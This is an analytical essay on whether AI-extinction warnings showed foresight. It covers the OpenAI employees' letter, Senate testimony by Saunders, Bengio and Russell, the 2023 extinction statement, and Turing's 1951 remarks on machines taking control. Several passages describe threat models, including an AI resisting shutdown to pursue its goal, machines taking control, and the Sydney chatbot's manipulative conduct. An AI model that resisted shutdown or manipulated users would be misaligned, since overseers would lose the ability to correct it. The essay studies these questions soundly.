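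The signatories wrote that AI companies had themselves acknowledged these risks, and they quoted three companies in the notes. OpenAI had pledged to operate "as if these risks are existential", the stronger line that the Future of Life Institute had left out a year earlier. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be dire" if a system more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests. Google DeepMind had considered it plausible that future systems could mount cyberattacks or develop weapons, and that alignment failures might lead them to cause unintended harm.

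These quotations support most of the range but provide little support for its far end. OpenAI's pledge describes how the company would behave, not how likely it thought disaster was, and Anthropic's sentence begins with "if". The nine notes also cover governments and outside experts, but only the last contains the word "extinction", and it quotes the public statement of May 2023, not a company document.

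The letter used warnings from OpenAI and other companies to show that they admitted to serious risks, not to prove that AI would kill people. It argued that the companies also held information about the risks that outsiders lacked, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. The letter therefore asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

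Companies that meant what they wrote had good reason to let their staff raise concerns. The argument holds even if the admissions were insincere, because the staff were then the people best placed to expose that.

VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* discussed the employees' letter alongside the recent departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan then raised it in a letter to Altman, which also described contract clauses under which departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised OpenAI. They quoted the employees' letter as saying that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The employees' letter does not contain those words. Its signatories wrote about AI companies in general,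 and the sharper phrase must have come from somewhere else.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, attached its text to the testimony he gave on 17 September to the subcommittee that had questioned Altman (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that the team responsible for controlling future systems no longer existed and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources.

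This is a witness's description of what he saw, not foresight or an admission by a company. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check the claim about security. If true, it was a reason for outside oversight regardless of one's views on extinction, and a stronger reason than old blog posts.

### Whether the warnings served the companies

An admission is less convincing if the speaker gains by making it. A founder who calls AI a threat to humanity is also telling investors that AI will be enormously powerful, and a company that asks for licences may want to keep out competitors who could not afford them.

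Both suspicions have some merit. The 2015 sentence seems to have helped Altman. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* recounts that he endeared himself to Musk with it. According to the suit described by Michigan Public (2024), Altman approached Musk that year over shared concerns about AI, and Musk then contributed more than $44 million to OpenAI. Musk's lawyers later alleged that Altman and others had courted him by "preying on" his concern about existential danger, as ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI* reported. Musk had every reason to present himself as the victim of a deception, so his account does not establish that Altman was insincere. But it does make it hard to argue that the sentence hurt Altman's interests.

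Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall another case of large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules are so burdensome that only big firms can comply. Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and Blumenthal, too, worried about rules that help "the big guys to get bigger". Altman's own posts offer some support for these concerns. Few founders think of themselves as bad guys, and in 2015 he wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

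The best reply to the charge that these warnings are advertising is their timing. When Altman called for regulation in March 2015, he had no lab to protect, and VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* noted that he generally thought technology was overregulated. The reply is incomplete in his case, because he co-founded OpenAI later that year. It works better for Legg, who told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted. Many found such talk "completely bonkers", so it would have been poor advertising.

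At the hearing Altman also argued that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and not on start-ups or open-source projects. This partly answers the worry about capture, although a licence required at the frontier would still hinder anyone trying to reach it. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one motive, but people want their companies to win for other reasons too. Marcus, a critic sitting beside him, generously assured the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent, though this is weak evidence of it.

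Altman's behaviour under questioning does not fit very well with the suspicion that talk of extinction was a sales pitch, or that he wanted licences in order to shut out rivals. When senators directly invited him to talk about extinction, he talked about jobs, leaving out the most dramatic reason for licensing. He may have judged that a milder warning would sound more credible, which would be shrewd but would not show that he was lying about the danger.

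Even if the objection that Altman's warnings are marketing succeeded completely, it would only remove his admission as evidence. A statement can be both profitable and true, and a listener who disregards everything Altman has said about extinction still has the earlier arguments for and against the danger.

### Foresight claims at the hearing

At the hearing, Hawley recalled that the psychologist Carl Jung had said a century ago that people's capacity for technology had outrun their moral ability to handle it. He added that the twentieth century "largely bore him out". His remarks contain the whole structure of the argument, a past warning followed by a claim that events confirmed it. Jung's warning is so general that almost any century with a large war would have confirmed it.

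Blumenthal made a more specific claim when he introduced Marcus as someone known for "anticipating many of the current limitations decades in advance". Marcus added a recent example, an essay he wrote before GPT-4 came out, predicting that the model would make things up and have trouble with physical and psychological reasoning. Unlike most of the old warnings about AI, the essay has a date and a claim that can be checked.

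Marcus was just as open about having misjudged Microsoft. The company had released a chatbot known as Sydney, which advised a journalist to get a divorce. Developers had withdrawn two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, after problems, and Marcus thought Microsoft should withdraw Sydney too. He had been right about the software, but he had not expected Microsoft to keep it available. He called this a wake-up call, and it led him to turn from writing mainly about technical matters to policy.

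In 2015 Altman had worried about machines that were too competent, but Marcus's past views support different concerns. Someone who expects AI to remain unreliable has reason to worry about false medical advice, fraud and manipulated elections, the dangers Marcus stressed. He told the senators that AGI was not that close, suggested fifty years for the sake of argument, and said of long-term risk, "I don't think that's where we are right now." Both men still asked the Senate for a new agency, so a senator could support one without deciding whose past views were the better guide.

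The two histories do matter for how soon an agency would have to be ready for AGI. Marcus had predicted that in twenty years people would laugh at how limited the reasoning of 2023's AI was. Sixteen months later, Saunders told the same subcommittee that OpenAI's newest system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal, and that AGI might plausibly be three years away. Marcus was right about the flaws in the 2023 models, but that gave him no special insight into how fast their developers would fix them.

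## The 2023 extinction statement and the scientists who changed their minds

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Altman signed it two weeks after giving Senate testimony that did not mention extinction. The statement contains no date, probability, mechanism or policy, and no claim about who foresaw what. The only support it offered readers was the list of signatories.

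### How the Center gathered the names

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then reached the major labs, where some employees signed it.

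Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, he also worried that with a longer text "people might object to small details". The pause letter had faced this problem two months earlier, when even some of its signatories disliked much of the text. Meyer observed that the 22-word statement hardly contained more of the technical nuance Altman had wanted, but that it left out the call for a pause.

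The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who worried privately could now see that Hinton was worried too, and that everyone else could see this too.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. No leader from Meta signed. The Center noted that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists.

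At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not believe that AI posed a risk of human extinction, which is what most readers took the statement to mean. He said so two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The statement's brevity left out details people might object to, but it also let people sign for different reasons.

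In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan questioned the authority of the industry signatories in particular. They argued that if these signatories feared extinction, they were best placed to prevent it, and that the rules the signatories had proposed would further cement their own power. The three also suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. Schneier quoted that passage and agreed with it.

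### The comparison with the atomic scientists

The Center for AI Safety did appeal to history in its publicity. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compared the growing concern about AI with early discussions of atomic energy and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb: "We knew the world would not be the same." Hendrycks added that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

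Oppenheimer, however, was recalling the first test, in July 1945, when the bomb already existed. An essay that Bengio published that August contains a better example of an early conversation. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. This is a good argument for preparing for something that experts consider unlikely. But Szilard also helped to prompt Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which encouraged the US government to begin the research that led to the bomb, so talking early may have hastened the weapon.

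Hendrycks also said that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19. That may be true, but specialists had warned of one for years, and the Center could easily have used the example to claim foresight but did not. Among the signatories, the environmentalist Bill McKibben came closest to making such a claim. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, which dates them to 1988, the year of Hansen's testimony. He hoped that people might deal with one of these challenges in time. His experience is a reason to act quickly on a real danger, but it can't show that AI is dangerous.

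Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced concerns only in private, though such private warnings can't be checked. Krueger remembers academic research differently. He went to study under Bengio after discovering neural networks in 2012, already worried about extinction and hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be. He found that "nobody was really thinking about it", and for most of his time in the field researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The two accounts are compatible, since much changed between 2012 and 2023. But the press release names Bengio four times and doesn't mention Krueger, although Krueger, who says he has raised the danger at every opportunity for over a decade, fits the story of the ignored expert much better than Bengio does.

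### Yoshua Bengio

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Russell. Russell told the senators that people had ignored a warning from Turing. Bengio instead said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT. He said human-level intelligence, previously thought "decades or even centuries away", might now arrive within a few years or decades. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he added that the underlying method was not revolutionary, but that he had been surprised by how much it improved with more data and computing power.

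Some of the language became stronger during the hearing. Bengio quoted Altman as saying there that if the technology went wrong, it could go "terribly wrong", but Altman had said "quite wrong". Blumenthal then said he thought the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it might be a few years but could also be a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research.

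Bengio had spoken about other harms before 2022. He contributed to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, led an international working group on responsible AI, and raised concerns about discrimination, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. He was much less worried about machines escaping human control. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that some people were greatly overestimating the field's progress.

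The fullest account of this period comes from Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, the August 2023 essay. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument about losing control, but it did not change his belief that AI research was on a good path. He describes himself as "somehow looking the other way". His reasons at the time were that:

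- human-level AI was decades to centuries away
- the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening
- society would gain a great deal from AI well before it became dangerous
- human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current systems, so it was hard to design safety measures for it

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that this would need ingredients current systems lacked, and he had spent more than two years on a training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. He now forecast with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

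Bengio's concern about extinction grew more slowly than his respect for ChatGPT. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained why he had signed the pause letter and wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He stressed that people might misuse AI, called the shorter-term risks "much more tangible", and distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk. About two months after the pause letter, he signed the extinction statement. The post is useful evidence because he wrote it while his views were changing, and it agrees with the more polished account he gave that August.

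Several later descriptions could make Bengio's concern about loss of control seem older than it was. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote in June 2023 that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. The earlier concerns he goes on to mention include bias and the concentration of power, but on its own the remark sounds like ten years of worry about catastrophe. Fortune's statement that he had warned for years was accurate about loss of control only if the years began in 2023.

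Other outlets overstated Bengio's regret. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that he had told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies this and says he was describing how hard the question is for people who have built their identity on doing something useful. He did tell TIME that it was like learning you had "been actually building a bomb". According to The Independent, he told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that major risks could arrive within five to ten years and that people should feel the urgency "in case it's just three years".

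### Geoffrey Hinton

The writer Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 and found him an "ebullient advocate" of an unfashionable research programme. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Wright contrasts the Hinton he met then with the sombre figure who now talks of catastrophe and even extinction.

Hinton had voiced some worries about AI before 2023. In 2015 The New Yorker reported a conversation in which he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He also told the magazine that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Asked why he continued his research, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". But he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. It is fair to quote his remark about control as an early warning, but omitting the 2070 estimate would hide why he did not act on it.

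In May 2023, Hinton told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and no longer did. Within days he was predicting 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Fortune (2024) quotes his advice from the Times interview to compare AI with how it had been five years earlier and "propagate it forwards". He also argued that digital systems have an advantage over brains because when one copy of a model learns something, all the others can have it at once, while a person who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it to someone else slowly. Bengio cited the same argument when explaining why he had changed his own mind. Readers don't have to rely on Hinton's authority to see that computers copy information faster than people do, but whether the copying leads to loss of control is a separate question.

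In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said he was "quite slow to understand some of the risks". He said autonomous weapons had always been an obvious danger. Other people had recognised 20 years earlier that AI might become smarter than humans, but he had seen this as a real and possibly imminent risk only a few years ago. Given what he said in 2015, he may be a little hard on himself. He had noticed the problem of control but thought it belonged to a later generation.

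Hinton's accounts of leaving Google also differ slightly. Roose reported in 2023 that Hinton said he had quit to speak more freely. In an oral-history interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. Both may be true, but the second makes his departure look less like a sacrifice. He also said he focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other threats, which fits his 2023 remark that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than his own.

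Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. In a telephone interview published in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously, and it probably has. But the committee gave him the prize for his work on neural networks, not for any judgement about where they would lead.

### What a change of mind is evidence of

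If a forecast was specific and the outcome was hard to guess, getting it right suggests that the forecaster understood something other people missed. Bengio and Hinton misjudged the timing, by their own account badly, despite knowing more about neural networks than almost anyone.

Their authority has to come from elsewhere, partly from having reached a conclusion they didn't want. Most people would prefer to think that their life's work is good, and Bengio writes that this makes researchers brush doubts aside or look for comforting arguments. When someone reaches the unwelcome conclusion anyway, the evidence was probably strong enough to overcome that resistance. There is a similar reason to trust admissions. Claims of surprise are also easier to believe than claims of foresight, because hindsight bias makes people think they expected what happened. Someone who changed their mind may still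 exaggerate how wrong they used to be, since that makes a better story.

But Bengio changed his mind mostly because of how fast AI was improving. He had read Russell's argument about control in 2019 and set it aside, partly because he thought the machines were far off. His change of mind is therefore fairly good evidence that serious researchers should expect advanced AI sooner, and weaker evidence that it will be uncontrollable.

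The two conversions are also not fully independent evidence, because Bengio drew on Hinton's argument about digital minds. A conversion goes against a person's interests most clearly when it happens. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so by then his reputation and his new organisation both depended partly on the danger being real. This is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but his later statements went less clearly against his interests than his first ones and so do not carry the same extra weight.

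The phrase "experts warned for decades" combines the long record of one group with the scientific standing of another. Yudkowsky, who had warned for about two decades by 2023, was never a leading builder of AI systems, and Hinton and Bengio, who had built the field, had not warned of extinction for decades. A minority had some of both. Russell had co-written the standard textbook and told the senators that he had spent most of the past decade on the problem of control, and Legg had been warning since at least 2011 while building DeepMind. Still, a decade or so is shorter than the phrase implies.

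The phrase also misplaces some of the blame. If a senator had asked the leading neural-network researchers about extinction in 2015, they would probably have said that human-level AI was a long way off. Governments that did nothing were following the prevailing expert opinion, which the experts who later changed their minds had helped to form.

Bengio's and Hinton's changes of mind support another argument for early action, one that doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the future correctly. If the people closest to the technology can misjudge its arrival by decades, governments can't count on them to tell them when to prepare. Bengio made roughly this point to the Senate when he said that if human-level AI came within five years, there would be too little time to deal with the threats. The argument still depends on there being a serious danger, which other eminent researchers dispute.

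### The researchers who were not persuaded

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He did not sign the statement. But Bengio testified that LeCun now also thought human-level AI might be a few years to a couple of decades away. LeCun and Bengio also agreed, against Hinton, that current systems still lacked something needed for reasoning. So LeCun's disagreement with Bengio over extinction was not mainly about timing.

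LeCun had given his main reason in 2019, in a Scientific American essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine could be highly intelligent without having them. In his testimony, Bengio described how the danger could arise without those drives. An AI system pursuing a goal someone gave it may conclude that it must not be turned off, because it can't achieve the goal if it is.

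LeCun's usual answer is that engineers will build in constraints and improve them as they go, as they did with aircraft. Replying to this kind of view, Bengio argued that people tend to fix loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there may be only a few chances to get it right. Much of the dispute is about whether the first serious failure would be small enough to learn from, and neither man's past record settles that.

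LeCun has also argued that large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." and that current systems were less intelligent than a cat. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that pursues a different approach. In January 2022 he predicted on a podcast that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but GPT-4 could answer such questions just over a year later. That counts against his view of language models, but his argument about drives doesn't depend on that view.

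Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, based his objection more on how far off the danger seemed. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This is close to the reasoning that Bengio gave up in 2023. After the extinction statement, Ng publicly asked to speak to people who were worried. He said he could not see how AI would cause extinction and that it seemed more likely to help with dangers such as pandemics. That October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking the fear to win rules that would burden open-source competitors. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that Hinton and Bengio supported.

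LeCun worked for a company that released powerful models openly, and Ng teaches and invests in AI, so neither dissenter was speaking against his own interests. Their reassurance is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than Bengio's alarm, although this has no bearing on their arguments.

The opinions of eminent scientists also reveal little about what most researchers think. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those they had invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier.

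## Turing's 1951 remark before the US Senate

At the hearing on 25 July 2023, Bengio told senators that the progress of AI had surprised him. Stuart Russell spoke next. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that Alan Turing, "the founder of computer science", had warned in 1951 that once AI outstripped our feeble powers, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell said people had "pretty much completely ignored this warning". He compared this to an alien civilisation emailing to announce its arrival and getting an out-of-office reply, but added that humanity was fortunately now back in the office and had read the email.

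Russell stated the foresight claim more compactly than most people have, by naming a famous forerunner, giving a date and saying that nobody had listened. He could not say that events had proved Turing right, because machines have not taken control. In his written testimony he instead offered evidence that other people had come to agree, noting that all three witnesses had signed the extinction statement, which shows that the warning has been heard but not that it is correct.

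### The argument around the quotation

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* devotes only a few lines to Turing. Russell based his case on how people design AI, which is to build machines that pursue objectives and then supply the objectives. If an objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine will pursue it more effectively, and may resist interference for the reason Bengio gave in his testimony. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

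As an example, he told the senators that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. Elsewhere in the written version he was more careful, saying that theory and simulations suggested this, but that the companies' secrecy had prevented the large experiments that could test it.

Language models worried Russell more because nobody chooses their objectives directly. The models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell or to find a spouse. Russell thought the models might acquire these goals too. He cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which kept declaring its love for a journalist no matter how often he changed the subject.

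He supported a new agency, licences for developers and a legal right to know whether one is talking to a machine. He also wanted regulators to take a system off the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists build weapons. He proposed banning specific behaviour because, he admitted, nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence.

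The argument does not depend on Turing's remark. But many people suspected in 2023 that fear of AI was a by-product of the excitement over ChatGPT or an invention of the companies selling AI. Quoting the remark was an effective answer to that suspicion because it dates from 1951, whether or not it was correct.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the senator

Russell's other historical case appears only in his written testimony. On 11 September 1933, at a meeting in Leicester, someone asked Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, whether people might unlock atomic energy in 25 or 30 years. Rutherford answered that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons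 to strike others.

Russell did not think that bigger language models would be enough to produce AGI, and he listed several conceptual breakthroughs that were still missing. A senator might reasonably have concluded that there was plenty of time, so Russell used the story to show that a missing idea can turn up overnight and that the most eminent person in the field may not see it coming. He concluded that it is far better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

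One example can refute the rule that a danger can be ignored if the leading expert calls it impossible, but it can't show how often leading experts are wrong, or in which direction. Experts have also expected technologies too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, and commercial fusion power has still not arrived.

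When Szilard had his idea in 1933, he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942. Rutherford was still badly wrong, since nine years is much less than 25. But during those nine years physicists noticed several signs that a chain reaction was becoming possible. With AI, the interval between the crucial idea and the dangerous machine might be similar, or it might be shorter because, as Russell pointed out, investors were already investing heavily in the search.

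Blumenthal had read the written testimony, and he began his questions by repeating Rutherford's remark. He drew a more optimistic lesson from it, saying that people had been wrong about the limits of human ingenuity "again and again and again", and he cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that "we know how to do big things". He said that controlling AI was the next big thing and that the email from the aliens was now "a siren blaring". He then asked the witnesses about threats to the 2024 election.

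Russell saw human ingenuity as the reason to worry, because someone might suddenly invent the missing piece, while Blumenthal saw it as the reason to think that Congress could cope. The anecdote fits both conclusions, which suggests that neither man based his on it.

### What Turing told the '51 Society

Russell took his quotation from *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, which the archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates to about 1951 and lists as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. The '51 Society was a radio programme that the BBC's Home Service produced at its Manchester studio, in which a guest gave a talk each week and a panel discussed it. The regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had both worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Turing was trying to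 start an argument among the panellists, some of whom were his friends, and he called his theory heretical in the title.

Turing spent most of the lecture disputing the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", not discussing danger. He proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. The machine would keep "indexes of experiences", lists of the situations it had been in, what it had done and whether the result was good or bad. He waited until near the end to consider what would follow if he was right.

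Russell printed two sentences from this ending, joined by an ellipsis. In the full passage, Turing asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were a genuine possibility. He said building them would meet great opposition unless people had become much more tolerant since the days of Galileo. Intellectuals in particular would be afraid of losing their jobs, but he thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. The line Russell quoted first, that the machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", is the second half of a sentence in the original, and it explains why the intellectuals would be so busy.

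The ellipsis replaces one sentence, in which Turing said that there would be no question of the machines dying, and that they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". He then concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell put a full stop after "control", but Turing's sentence continues "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

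The sentence Russell replaced with an ellipsis gives the reasons for Turing's "therefore", which are that machines never die and can learn from one another, so they will pull ahead of people, who die and teach slowly. This is close to the argument that changed Hinton's mind in 2023, and it is probably the most impressive foresight in the lecture. Russell would have strengthened his case by keeping it. His cuts at the beginning and end make Turing sound graver, since the full passage opens with a joke about professors and closes with a reference to a comic novel.

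*Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 satire, describes a country that has abolished advanced machinery. A scholar there once argued that machines were evolving much faster than people, who were already becoming their servants by feeding and tending them. His fellow citizens believed him and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. If Turing meant the reference seriously, he was imagining that people would slowly become dependent on machines, not that machines would suddenly revolt.

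Butler had first published the idea in 1863 in a New Zealand newspaper, 88 years before Turing's remark. The greater age of his warning does not make it more convincing. He was writing about steam-age machinery, and nobody would regulate neural networks on that basis.

### A danger "not astronomically remote"

Turing came closer to a warning in another talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", people would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humans. People did not worry about that, he said, because it would take millions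 of years, but the new danger was much closer and could certainly "give us anxiety".

Turing also said that the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". Russell could have quoted this talk, in which Turing actually used the word "danger", but the senators would then have heard that Turing allowed up to a thousand years. In Russell's written testimony, the aliens say that they will arrive "in 50 years". That figure is Russell's, and Turing did not attach it to the loss of control in either talk. The comparison also makes Turing's warning seem more certain than it was, because aliens would know when they planned to arrive, while Turing was speculating about machines that nobody had built.

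Not many people heard the talk. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) cites a 1949 estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical Third Programme broadcast, compared with a few million for popular programmes on the BBC's other services. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* gives a figure of about 100,000 and adds that 30% of Britain could not hear the station clearly or at all. The audience was influential, though, and had a far higher share of academics than the general population. About a third of it was working class.

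Jones found only one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly magazine, The Listener. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", not "because it frightens me". This was a fair response, since Turing had spent most of the talk on whether it was reasonable to call a computer a brain.

Whether people ignored Turing depends on which of his claims one has in mind. They certainly argued with him about thinking machines. In 1949 he told The Times that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, and a Benedictine monk wrote in to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from him. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had attacked the whole idea that year, debated him on the radio in January 1952, in the programme published as Turing and Braithwaite (1952),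 *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*

But these critics mostly disputed whether machines could think, and few asked what would happen if they could. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, reviewed BBC talks on machine intelligence from the decade after the war and named Norbert Wiener as the only speaker he knew of who recognised that computers might raise social issues. Jones had studied Turing's broadcast closely, so he evidently did not count the remark about danger. Russell's complaint is therefore fair if it is about that remark, though Turing himself was not ignored.

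### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Turing did make one forecast precise enough to score. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected that by the end of the twentieth century, a machine with storage of a billion bits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of conversation (KubeDojo, *The Imitation Game*). The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if the interrogator were only guessing.

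The forecast has several parts, and they did not all turn out the same way.

- **Storage.** A billion bits is 125 megabytes. An ordinary home computer had roughly that much working memory in 2000 and far more on its disk, so Turing was right on time.
- **The game.** No machine played it well enough by 2000. Entrants to the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the game, were still easy to catch out. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five minutes, when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. The interrogators were therefore right only 27% of the time. Turing was about a quarter of a century early.
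- **The size of the machine.** He guessed much too low. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the Senate had 175 billion adjustable parameters. Even at one bit each, they would need 175 times the storage Turing allowed.
- **Opinion.** He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. In 2000 they could not, and many people would still object today.

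This is a respectable record for someone writing when, as Maurice Wilkes told BBC listeners a year later, the working electronic computers could be counted on one hand. Turing was also partly right about the method. He expected to teach a machine rather than write out everything it should do. Today's models do learn from examples and feedback, though nobody raises them like children.

The forecast, however, was about conversation. A machine can pass for human over five minutes of typing and be no threat, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about whether machines will take control. Turing's date was also wrong, and a government that had trusted it would have prepared for talking machines about 25 years too early. That may be better than preparing 25 years too late, but it would have made the next warning less convincing.

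Turing gave different dates for different achievements. He expected machines to survive five minutes of questioning in about 50 years. When Newman asked him in the 1952 discussion about a contest with no questions barred, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance. He also thought machines might surpass people at some point in the next thousand years. Quoting only one of these figures can make him seem either urgent or relaxed.

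### Warning, propaganda or satire

Turing's activities suggest that he was not raising an alarm. He worked on early computers, wanted machines to become intelligent and spent years defending that goal. His friend, the logician Robin Gandy, said the 1950 paper was intended less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda" to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines.

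In that paper Turing even dismissed fear of thinking machines. He called it the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope such machines are impossible. He thought the objection didn't deserve a refutation and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps to be found in the transmigration of souls. In a 1948 report he had described similar worries as "purely emotional".

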